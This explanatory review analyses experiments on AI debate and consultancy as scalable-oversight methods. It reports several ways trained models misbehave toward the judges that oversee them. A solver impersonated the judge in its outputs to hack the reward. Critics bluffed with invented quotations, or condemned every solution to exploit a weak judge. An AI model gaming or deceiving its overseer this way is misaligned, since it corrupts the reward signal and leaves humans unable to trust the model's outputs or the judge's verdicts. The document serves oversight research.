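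One model, the proposer, wrote an answer. The experiment used four formats, which varied whether there was a critic and whether there were further rounds after the opening. In openings-only consultancy, the judge saw only the answer. In full consultancy, the proposer also defended it over two rounds. In openings-only debate, the judge saw the answer and an opening statement from a critic, who had read the answer and either agreed or disagreed with it. Full debate added two rounds in which the proposer and critic wrote at the same time, after reading the previous round.

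The judge had to say whether the answer was correct. Elasky and colleagues scored it with macro-F1, which starts from two quantities for each kind of verdict. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of "correct" verdicts that are true, and recall is the share of right answers that receive one. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". In one of the debate conditions, about 737 of every 1,000 programs were correct, and the judge accepted 703 of those along with 87 incorrect ones. Its F1 was 0.92 for "correct" and 0.74 for "incorrect", for a macro-F1 of 0.83. A judge that accepted every program would have been 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 would have been only 0.42, because it would never have caught an error. This is why the researchers preferred macro-F1 to accuracy.

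The four formats for that pairing, with Qwen3.5-122B as the speakers and Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, gave these scores.

| Macro-F1, Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B | No critic | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| No later speeches | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Two rounds of later speeches | 0.692 | 0.833 |

The critic made a large difference in both rows. The later speeches raised the score slightly without a critic and lowered it slightly with one. The next table gives the critic's contribution for all five pairings, in points (hundredths) of macro-F1, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the judge read the later speeches.

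| Speakers and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | Openings-only debate minus openings-only consultancy | Verdicts the later speeches left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 93.6% |
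| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 86.6% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy on the first three pairings. On the last two, the researchers detected no gain, though they could have missed one smaller than about three to five points. The difference between full debate and openings-only debate, calculated from the reported scores and error rates, was less than two points on every pairing.

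The evidence that later speeches don't help is strongest for the larger Qwen pairing, where they changed 36 of 976 verdicts and left the judge with slightly more errors. A rough calculation from these counts suggests that the later speeches are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than half a percentage point. For Opus, they changed 7 of 119 verdicts, but there were too few puzzles to rule out a benefit of about five percentage points.

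On the smallest pairing, the later speeches did influence the judge, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections. Wrongly rejected answers fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of the total, while wrongly accepted answers rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The proposer's defence apparently saved about as many bad answers as good ones from rejection. Overall accuracy barely changed as a result, so anyone looking only at that figure would have concluded that this judge ignored the rebuttals.

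Openings-only debate still contains a refutation because the critic had read the answer. In the notation of the 2018 debate proposal, it already has the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so cutting the later speeches removes only the third and later steps. In a debate between two assigned answers with simultaneous openings, the same cut would remove every reply. Only in that second design, therefore, does an openings-only condition allow a comparison of refutation with no refutation.

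### Did the choice of measure create the gain?

A judge that agrees more readily can get a lower macro-F1 even if it is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are right, and a judge ignores the evidence and says "correct" at random on a share p of the questions. Its F1 is p ÷ (0.5 + p) for "correct" and (1 − p) ÷ (1.5 − p) for "incorrect". If p is 0.5, both equal 0.50, and so does the macro-F1. If p is 0.9, they are 0.64 and 0.17, and the macro-F1 is about 0.40, ten points lower.

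Consultancy makes judges more likely to agree, so debate could have scored better just by making them less likely to. Looking at right and wrong answers separately helps test this. Elasky and colleagues report, in percentage points, how the judge's rate of agreement with the proposer changed when the critic's opening was added to the bare answer.

| Speakers and judge | Change when the answer was right | Change when the answer was wrong | Difference |
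|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | 32.8 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | 24.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | 4.0 |

If a guessing judge only became less willing to agree, both columns would fall by the same amount. That kind of general change can't explain the first two rows, where the judge accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The Opus judge was different because it rejected many right answers without a critic. With the critic, it accepted more answers of both kinds, so it may have become more willing to agree in general, but the increase was about four times as large for right answers.

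Another check is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong answers. It is 50% for any judge who guesses, however often that judge says "correct". Assuming the same share of right answers in both formats, the published error rates give full debate a balanced accuracy 13 or 14 points higher than full consultancy on the three successful pairings, and higher by one point or less on the others. The objection is right about the measure, but it does not explain the result, because random guessing at the rates at which these judges actually said "correct" would account for only one or two points of the macro-F1 gains.

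### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage". The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The first part matches the results. In the three successful pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was roughly 12 to 19 points higher than the judge's when working alone, calculated from their error rates. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, or worse. In every pairing, including those where debate had no effect, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this more obvious candidate doesn't explain why debate succeeded in only some pairings.

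For the second part, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. Among correct verdicts, the successful judges had checked in 78–100% of cases in every format. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. No human verified these ratings, but the drop is large enough that moderate errors would not remove it.

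Two programming problems show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree (a branching network of nodes), for which some totals are impossible. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. The Qwen judge worked through a case with three nodes, where the program accepts a total of 3 although the minimum is 5, and correctly rejected the program. Without the critic, the judge had retraced the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program.

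In the other problem, the correct output for n = 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic raised this case in its final speech, although it misreported the output as 0. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table crediting the program with a special rule for n = 0 that it did not contain, and endorsed the program with 99% confidence. The rebuttal contained the decisive point but the judge failed to use it, so a good rebuttal can appear useless because the judge is weak.

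Five pairings are very few for inferring a general condition. A measure unrelated to debate's success would still rank the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten. The paper considers at least four measures, and with four independent ones the chance that at least one would fit by luck is about 34%. The critic's advantage is also linked by construction to the gain from the critic's opening, because both are calculated by subtracting the score of a judge who sees only the answer. A judge who happens to do badly alone therefore raises both.

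The two parts of the condition also failed on the same pairings, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. Both logic pairings succeeded, and the successful pairings had the more capable models, so the task or the models' general ability could also explain the results. In every pairing, the critic and judge came from the same model family and might miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis, which seems right. A good test would be to choose new pairings by their critic–judge gap and predict the gains before running any debates.

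### A critic who is free to agree

The 2018 argument for debate is about opponents with conflicting goals, but the critic in this experiment was not that kind of opponent and seems closer to a second expert. The instructions described the exchange as a "COLLABORATIVE code review", in which both models win if the answer is right and the critic says so.

On the successful pairings, judges who read the critic's opening scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. A judge who copied the critic's verdict without reading its reasons would have done about as well. The experiment needs another condition, in which the judge sees only whether the critic agrees. If that judge did equally well, the benefit would come from the critic's opinion, and the quality of its arguments would hardly matter.

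A mostly honest critic also leaves few cases in which a rebuttal could matter. Critics agreed with the proposer in 68–82% of cases, depending on the pairing, so most of the later speeches had no dispute to settle. On the larger Qwen pairing, the critic disagreed in about 23% of cases and was usually right. It objected to a correct program in 3.5% of all cases, the only ones where a truthful defence by the proposer could have corrected it. Averaging over all the questions would hide even a large effect in so small a group. Reporting the effect of the later speeches separately for each kind of disagreement would be much more informative.

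In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues made the critic a real opponent by giving it exactly the reward that the solver lost. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words.

Letting the solver answer the critic nearly made up for this weakening, even though it had not helped the normal judge in preliminary runs. The transcripts suggest that replies helped because the critic often bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed when the solver could not respond. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

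These two experiments suggest that a reply is most useful when the critic is unreliable and the judge cannot catch its mistakes. That is still a guess, because the tasks and models differ and only one of the experiments trained its speakers. But scalable oversight has to deal with an untrusted model playing the critic, and the result with honest critics provides little evidence about that case.

### When both speakers are wrong

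If an experimenter assigns two opposing answers, one of them right, the judge only has to choose between them, but speakers who produce their own answers can both be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported a study in which both speakers were sometimes wrong and debate made the results much worse.

They used programming tasks and an earlier set of ARC puzzles, with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B as speakers and smaller models as judges. In one format, two speakers each proposed a program and argued about both, and the judge could accept either, both or neither. When both GPT-5-mini programs were wrong, the judge's accuracy was 11% after a debate and 62% after two separate consultancies. Across all programming tasks in this format, the judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the programs.

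Debate changed 21% of verdicts compared with showing the judge only the programs, and about three quarters of those changes were for the worse. Consultancy changed fewer than 5%. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident speakers answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. They concluded at the time that the speeches added nothing measurable to the answers themselves.

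The May paper gives another explanation for the high rate of wrong acceptances, which Elasky and colleagues attribute to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the programming benchmark. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both speakers wrote programs that gave ten and the judge accepted them, so both programs failed the test and the judge's decision was counted as wrong. When the researchers reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original benchmark, they found at least one problem, sometimes a minor one, in 57% of them.

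Label errors distort results most when the speakers are usually right. Suppose models truly fail 10% of tasks, and faulty tests reject good answers on another 5%. A third of the recorded failures would then be correct programs, and a judge would be marked wrong for accepting them. In the February study, both GPT-5-mini programs passed the tests on 82% of tasks, so the remaining cases may well have included many such errors. The 11% figure is therefore weak evidence that debate misled the judge, though it may have. Rerunning the same formats on tasks with reliable labels, and reporting the both-wrong cases separately, would show how much of the apparent damage was real.

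Some experiments exclude these cases by design. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used expert-level questions that two models had answered differently, with at least one answer correct. In their debate condition, neither model could change its answer. In the alternative, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer after each exchange. Judges were 62.1% accurate with the alternative and 49.2% with debate.

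In this protocol, a reply can persuade the other speaker as well as the judge. Ignoring some small errors, the paper's formula for accuracy is

accuracy ≈ P(both end up right) + P(they still disagree) × P(judge picks the right one)

The first term depends almost entirely on the speakers, because the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, probably even when it is wrong. So the gain may show that strong models can correct each other without showing that their exchange improved the judge's judgment. Jiang and colleagues assume that the speakers follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that both protocols are vulnerable to a dishonest model.

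### When a reply could still matter

The openings-only results show that these judges gained little from reading these rebuttals, but not whether expecting a rebuttal changes what speakers write first. The debate instructions used by Elasky and colleagues told the models that several rounds of discussion would follow. A critic might have written a more careful opening because it expected an answer, and cutting the answer from the transcript would not remove that benefit. A developer who stopped using replies altogether could lose it, especially with trained models, which would learn that nobody would challenge them. To test this, an experimenter could tell half of the speakers that no reply will follow, then compare the judge's accuracy between the two groups using only their openings.

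Longer debates could also behave differently, but programming is a poor task for testing this. A program is wrong if a single input breaks it, so one good objection can settle the dispute. In the 2018 proposal, later turns matter because the judge can't check the first objection and the speakers have to narrow it down. In a recursive debate, they do this repeatedly, choosing one disputed step of an argument, then one disputed part of that step, until they reach something the judge can check. Two rounds of speeches about a program that the judge can trace for itself barely test this idea.

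Human judges might also use replies that language models ignore. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words, and people's judgments improved. But the study had no condition without the later turns, so the opening statements alone might have been enough to produce the improvement.

More skilled debaters could change the result too. In the February study, Elasky and Nakasako also had the speaker write four versions of each speech and kept the one that scored highest. On the ARC puzzles with one GPT-5-mini proposer, this raised the judge's accuracy with debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On the programming tasks, selection slightly favoured consultancy. Every speech was selected this way, so the results don't show whether better openings or better replies were responsible. Repeating the experiment with only the openings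 selected, and then with only the replies selected, would separate the two effects.

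## Separating the effect of training from the effect of format

An evaluation-only baseline changes what the judge sees but not how the speakers were trained, as when a judge reads the same consultants' arguments one at a time and then side by side. It can't test the effect of training pressure, because any habits the speakers picked up in training are present in both conditions and cancel out when the conditions are compared.

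Experiments with untrained speakers have a similar limit. Removing rebuttals made almost no difference in the 2026 experiment, but *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about that experiment, warns that rebuttals could still be valuable during training. Testing this requires a training-time baseline, in which speakers are trained under a different reward and the judge reads their output in the same format as the debaters' output.

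### The training-by-format grid

Combining two kinds of training with three formats gives six conditions. The grid below marks the conditions that Arnesen and colleagues ran. They trained some models to give two speeches and others to give only one, so the grid has two rows for each number of speeches.

| Speakers' training | Single format (judge reads one side) | Double format (both sides, no replies) | Debate format (both sides, with replies) |
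|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, two speeches | Run | Run | Not run |
| Debate, two speeches | Not run | Not run | Run |
| Consultancy, one speech | Run | Run | Impossible |
| Debate, one speech | Not run | Run | Impossible |

The format changes along each row, and the training changes between the rows of each pair. Double consultancy (75%) and debate (77%) differ in both. When each side gives only one speech, neither side can reply to the other, so a debate has the same format as double consultancy. This format is therefore the only one with results for both kinds of training.

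The missing results for debaters in the single format may matter most in practice, because a developer who trains a model through debate will often deploy it without an opponent. If a judge who read only one side did better with a trained debater than with a trained consultant, the benefit of debate training would extend to use without an opponent. Testing this would require a new prompt and new verdicts but no new training.

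The grid also needs a row for speakers with no reward training. Without it, a gap between debaters and consultants could mean either that debate training improved the speeches or that consultancy training made them worse. Someone who never planned to train consultants would care only about the improvement.

### Training by self-play

Training began with imitation. A small open model learned from 2,574 debate speeches, 564 from the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected and 2,010 from GPT-4-Turbo debaters. The consultants started from the same model but learned from 2,530 consultancy speeches.

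Next, each debater argued against a copy of itself. In every debate, one side wrote two versions of its opening, and each was paired with the same opening from the opponent to start two separate debates. In each of these, that side wrote two versions of its second speech, which produced four finished transcripts for the judge, who read them all.

The reward for a second speech was the judge's final confidence in that side's answer. The reward for an opening was the average of that confidence over the two transcripts that contained it. If one opening led to final confidences of 80% and 60%, and the other to 50% and 40%, their rewards would be 0.70 and 0.45.

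The last step used a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Ordinary DPO uses only the order, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to keep the size of the difference, so they gave each pair a target:

target preference = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

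Here C₀ and C₁ are the rewards for the two speeches, and γ sets how strongly the target responds to the difference between them. For debaters γ was 7, so the two openings above would have a target of σ(7 × 0.25), or 85%, where ordinary DPO would have aimed for 100%. Training moves the model's own preference between the speeches toward the target, while discouraging it from drifting too far from the starting model.

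They ran this process twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions and restarting from the imitation-trained model to train on all the pairs so far. Consultants were trained the same way, except that the judge scored their speeches without seeing an opposing speech.

Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer to the same question, so a debater with the wrong answer learns to defend it more convincingly. The debaters' reward does not depend on which answer is correct, so the method does not by itself ensure that judge accuracy will rise. Judge accuracy was nevertheless four points higher with the fully trained debater than with the imitation-trained one, while consultancy training produced no clear trend.

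### When the two formats are identical

The intended difference in the one-speech comparison was how the speakers had been trained. The debaters had been rewarded by a judge who saw both speeches, and the consultants by a judge who saw only one.

At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. By the halfway point, every debate checkpoint produced more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint. These differences were statistically significant except against the final consultancy checkpoint.

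This is the most direct evidence that training against an opponent makes speeches more useful to a judge. The gap can't come from replies, since there were none, or from side-by-side comparison, since the judge could compare the speeches in both conditions. The debaters and consultants had also imitated different transcripts and were following different instructions, but these differences are less likely explanations because the judge did equally well with both groups at the start.

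The exception is hard to explain if consultancy training teaches a speaker to exploit the judge, because the most heavily trained consultant should then be the least helpful and have the widest gap with the debaters. Instead, accuracy with one-speech consultants drifted upwards, although the trend was too noisy to be significant (p > 0.15). The result at the final checkpoint may be due to chance, or the consultants may have been catching up. The checkpoints are also successive versions of the same models, so several significant differences across them are not independent confirmations.

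Arnesen and colleagues suggest that one-speech training discourages unsupported claims, even without the threat of a reply, because such claims look weaker beside an opponent's well-supported speech and so earn the debater less reward. A consultant can make the same claims without an opposing speech to expose their weakness.

### What the speakers learned

The two-speech models changed in ways that fit this account. During training, the number of quoted words in the debaters' speeches rose by 96%. Consultants quoted 70% less, but this change varied so much that it was barely significant.

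Arnesen and colleagues also had a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, score the same speakers. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Debaters therefore seem to have learned to make cases that persuade judges in general, while consultants learned at least some tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

The gap between the correlations may exaggerate this difference. Debaters' win rates rose from 31% to 67% during training, while consultants' rose only from 36% to 50%. Correlations tend to be lower when the values cover a narrower range, because the same noise hides more of the trend. Comparing checkpoints with a similar spread of win rates would be fairer.

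The increase in quotation also makes the four candidate causes harder to separate. If trained debaters help the judge because they quote more, training pressure and extra information aren't competing explanations, since the training produces the extra information. A developer might then get the same benefit more easily by rewarding a consultant for quoting. Repeating the one-speech comparison with a fixed number of quoted words could test whether quoting more explains the benefit. Any remaining gap would have to come from which passages the speakers chose or what they wrote about them.

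### Other differences between debaters and consultants

The debaters and consultants differed in more than whether they had an opponent.

| | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts to imitate | Debates | Consultancies |
| Learning rate in the second round | Lower than in the first | Same as in the first |
| Reward scale γ | 7 | 10 |
| Instructions | Criticise the opponent's arguments | Offer new material; the assigned answer may be wrong |

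The reward scale changes how much the model learns from a given pair. With γ at 10, the target for the two openings in the example above would be 92% instead of 85%. Arnesen and colleagues lowered the debaters' learning rate because debaters then won more often, but found no such benefit for consultants. Tuning each kind of speaker separately is reasonable if the aim is to see each at its best, but it means that debaters and consultants no longer differ only in their reward.

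The equal start doesn't completely rule out these explanations. Two models might be equally helpful at first, but differences in their transcripts could still cause training to change them in different ways.

A larger weakness is that the published comparison trains only one debater and one consultant, and two runs with identical settings can turn out differently by chance. Testing the same models on more questions does not reduce that variation. A stronger comparison would train several debaters and several consultants with the same settings, all starting from one model that had been trained to imitate both debate and consultancy transcripts.

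### Earlier attempts

The same group, the NYU Alignment Research Group, had already tried the one-speech comparison in a preliminary report. It tested 16 speakers, made by combining four versions of older open models with four settings for how many draft speeches to choose from. Debate was more accurate than ensembled consultancy (p < 0.01) but did not differ significantly from double consultancy (p = 0.38). The group concluded that any value of debate training would appear only in longer debates or more capable models.

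That average was a weak test of training pressure, because only one of the four versions had gone through DPO. If debate training had given that version a four-point advantage and the other three none, the average advantage would have been one point. The later experiment found a gap without making the debates longer, so longer debates were evidently not needed to produce one. But it also used a newer model and more training, and researchers should have less confidence in an effect that appears only on the second attempt than in one that appears on both.

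Anthropic (2023) had trained debaters even earlier. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one statement about a hidden QuALITY passage, without seeing the other's. The reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers. In another experiment, the judge also trained on the correct answers while the debaters trained against it. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps.

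Those accuracies average over a range of debaters at each stage of the judge's training, so they mostly measure how much the judge learned. When the judge was held fixed, stronger debaters did not clearly make it more accurate. In the comparison conditions, judges saw no speeches and their accuracy stayed at about 67%. This shows that the speeches helped, but the study had no trained consultants, so it couldn't separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of training in general.

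### Reward hacking in mathematics

In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues use as their main outcome how often the trained model solves a problem correctly without a critic or judge. They do so because they see debate as a way to make the reward accurate during training, as they explain in a companion post.

The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote a solution, and a smaller, fixed judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was right. The solver's reward, r, was the share of favourable votes. In the debate condition, another copy of the model criticised the solution before the vote and received a reward of 1 − r. Both conditions used the same starting model, the same judge and the same kind of problems.

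Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall, during training, in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

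Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.63 and the average reward is about 0.75. If the solver later learns to make the judge accept 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.94 while the MCC falls to 0.29. The solver would appear to improve rapidly even though it solved no more problems than before.

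Under RLAIF, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions did so by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and its MCC fell steadily. The solver's accuracy eventually declined too. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held up after its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with RLAIF. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and that result.

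Kenton and colleagues measure the solver's accuracy when it works alone, so the gain must come from something about training, not from the format of the test. During training, the critic both gave the judge more information and put pressure on the solver, and either could explain the gain.

Using a frozen critic helps separate the effect of training from the effect of format, because the judge still gets a critique but the critic can't adapt to the solver or the judge. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside the solver is essential. This supports the explanation that the benefit comes from adversarial training rather than from critiques as such, though preliminary runs are weak evidence that such training is essential.

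The two conditions also differed in how fast the solver learned. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep it stable, and only about half of each debate batch trained the solver to write solutions. So the debate-trained solver had less opportunity to learn to exploit any judge in the same number of steps. This could explain part of the delay in reward hacking. It explains the higher peak less naturally, because a slower run along the same path should reach the same peak later, unless gentler training itself gives better results. Running RLAIF at the slower settings would separate the effect of slower learning from the effect of debate.

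The averages cover three RLAIF runs and four debate runs, which is better than one run of each. The debate runs used different word limits and prompts, but their results varied about as much as those of the RLAIF runs.

Kenton and colleagues found that, after enough training, the critic was just as adversarial when told to confirm correct solutions as when told to make the strongest case against every solution. They also prompted solvers to give wrong answers, and training brought accuracy back to a similar peak under both RLAIF and debate. Differences in prompts may therefore matter less as training continues, though the speakers in the QuALITY experiment, who were given different instructions, may not have trained long enough for this to happen.

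### When the critic exploits the judge

A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss had a less reassuring result. It also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The lower baseline was a solver trained alone to convince that judge, and the upper was one trained on correct answers. Debate-trained solvers fell between the two, but the judge became less accurate because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In the longer of two debate formats, it first agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in a final speech that the solver couldn't answer.

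A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The solver's progress therefore depends on whether right solutions earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose 90% of solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of right ones and 60% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85%. If the critic's attacks reduce those acceptance rates to 30% and 10%, accuracy falls to 36%. But right solutions are then three times as likely as wrong ones to earn a reward, so the solver can keep learning from them.

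A training study should report the solver's accuracy and the judge's accuracy separately. A developer who wanted only good solutions might accept an accurate solver with an unreliable judge, but one who planned to rely on the judge's verdicts could not.

This experiment used the same starting model, judge and problems for the debate and baseline runs, so it can identify the effect of debate training as a whole. It didn't include a frozen critic, so it can't separate the effect of the information in critiques from the effect of training against an opponent that is also learning. The curves came from a single random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline's. With a stronger judge, the baseline and debate runs were no longer clearly different.

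Kenton and colleagues think the starting model in that experiment was already too good at its easier problems, which had led the other team to limit the model's reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, critics also exploited the judge until the researchers imposed word limits, and they think this is the likely default without such restrictions. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report a related problem in prover–estimator debate, where one speaker breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Their trained models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or fell into uninformative exchanges. Training may not produce honest play even when theory predicts that honest play wins. In their review of this research, Carro and colleagues describe preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

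### Choosing the best of N speeches

Training takes a lot of compute, so researchers often imitate it by having a model write N speeches and keeping the one the judge finds most convincing. This best-of-N method optimizes the speeches to convince the judge but doesn't change the model, so nothing the model does on one question affects the next.

The amount of pressure is easy to calculate. Rank a pool of N speeches from 1, the least convincing, to N, and draw n of them at random, allowing repeats. The probability that the speech with rank r is the best one drawn is

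(r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With 50 speeches, the best of ten random draws is the top speech about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. But selection rarely turns up behavior that the model almost never produces. If one solution in 10,000 impersonated the judge, only about one set of ten in 1,000 would contain an example. Reinforcement learning can keep rewarding a rare trick until it appears in nearly every solution, as happened under RLAIF. Imitating training through selection therefore probably understates both what debate training can teach and how badly a speaker can exploit a judge.

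Anthropic found that reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection each made Claude 2 more successful in debates, and that using both helped more than using either alone.

Best-of-N lets experimenters control the selection pressure on the solver and the critic separately. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. From these samples, the group could calculate what would happen with any amount of selection on either side. The main tests covered 28 questions in programming, formal mathematics and visual logic puzzles.

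On the programming questions, selecting solutions for the judge's approval raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary, unselected critic removed this problem. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference in any of the three areas. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from having a critic at all, rather than from making it a better opponent.

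That seems to contradict the frozen-critic result in the Kenton experiments, but a best-of-N solver, unlike a trained one, can't learn a trick on one problem and repeat it on the next, so its critic never has to keep up with a changing opponent. Sonnet 4.6 may also have been a good enough critic without any selection. Arcadia Alignment doesn't treat its result as conclusive, partly because the estimates became noisier as selection increased. It suggests that stronger critics may matter only once the solver begins to exploit an ordinary one.

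### Plotting accuracy against optimisation

Comparing protocols at a single checkpoint can make either one look better. Debate took longer to reach its peak in the Kenton experiments, so an early comparison would favour RLAIF and a late one would favour debate. Comparing the best checkpoint from each run avoids this, but finding that checkpoint requires correct answers, which a developer relying on debate for real oversight would not have. Plotting performance across checkpoints shows what happens when training continues for too long. It also reveals the warning sign seen in the best-of-N programming results, where success with the judge kept rising as accuracy fell.

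Training steps are a poor horizontal axis when learning rates differ. Win rates are better, but a debater facing an equal copy of itself wins about half the time, however skilled it is. Arnesen and colleagues avoided this problem by having every checkpoint debate every other one. Kenton and colleagues played solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and found that the solver stopped improving consistently after about 40% of training and the critic after about 25%.

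A consultant's win rate measures how often the judge agrees with a speaker who has no opponent, so a 60% win rate doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation for a consultant as it does for a debater. A more neutral measure would be how far training has shifted each model's output probabilities.

A rising curve for debate doesn't establish training pressure by itself, because speakers might learn to quote better under any reward. The estimate should come from the difference between two changes, with the format held constant:

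(debaters late − debaters early) − (consultants late − consultants early)

Each term is judge accuracy. In the one-speech experiment, the two early accuracies were about equal, so the difference between the two late accuracies is the estimate. In two-speech rounds, the same calculation would need either debaters who write their second speeches without seeing the opponent's first, or consultants who reply to each other. Nobody has yet run either condition.

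## Keeping the judge, prompts and computation equal

Two conditions meant to differ in one feature can end up differing in several. Researchers have to choose the judge, write its instructions, set limits on the speeches and decide how to handle failed runs. Any of these choices can favour one condition, and the resulting difference will look like an effect of the protocol.

### One set of speeches, four different leads

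In the programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues, debate's macro-F1 lead over open consultancy shrank when they collected new verdicts on the same speeches with a larger judge, a simpler prompt, or both.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Smaller judge, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
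| Larger judge, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (p = 0.12) |

The original prompt included instructions for the judge to trace an example through the program, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to reject a program only if it could name an input that breaks it, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The simpler prompt omitted all four. Elasky and colleagues wrote the simpler prompt because they had seen the judge in debates sometimes reject a correct program that both speakers had endorsed. In one case the judge claimed that an index of −1 would corrupt the end of a list, although the preceding line of code prevents this.

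The change was meant to fix debate, but it raised debate's score by only 1.4 points and consultancy's by 8.2, possibly because the same instructions are harder to follow in a consultancy. A judge who needs a failing input can take one from the critic in a debate, but has to invent one in a consultancy, which has no critic. The warning about the proposer's defence also applies to every speech in a consultancy but only to some in a debate. The same prompt may therefore affect the two conditions differently.

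The lead shrank because consultancy's score rose, so each of the four figures, including the 14-point lead, applies only to one judge using one prompt. For a developer who has only the smaller judge, 7.3 points is the better estimate, because both formats did best with the simpler prompt. The larger judge is the same model as the speakers, so the small leads in the last two rows are weak evidence about supervising a stronger model.

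With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the simpler prompt lowered the scores of all four formats by 2.4 to 6.9 points, so it isn't better in general. Formatting may explain part of the drop, since the share of debate verdicts the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. Elasky and colleagues did not rerun the two logic pairings with the simpler prompt, so debate's leads in those pairings could shrink too.

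Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two protocols. Jiang and colleagues found that their collaborative protocol beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges. With two tiers of stronger judges, it lost to debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

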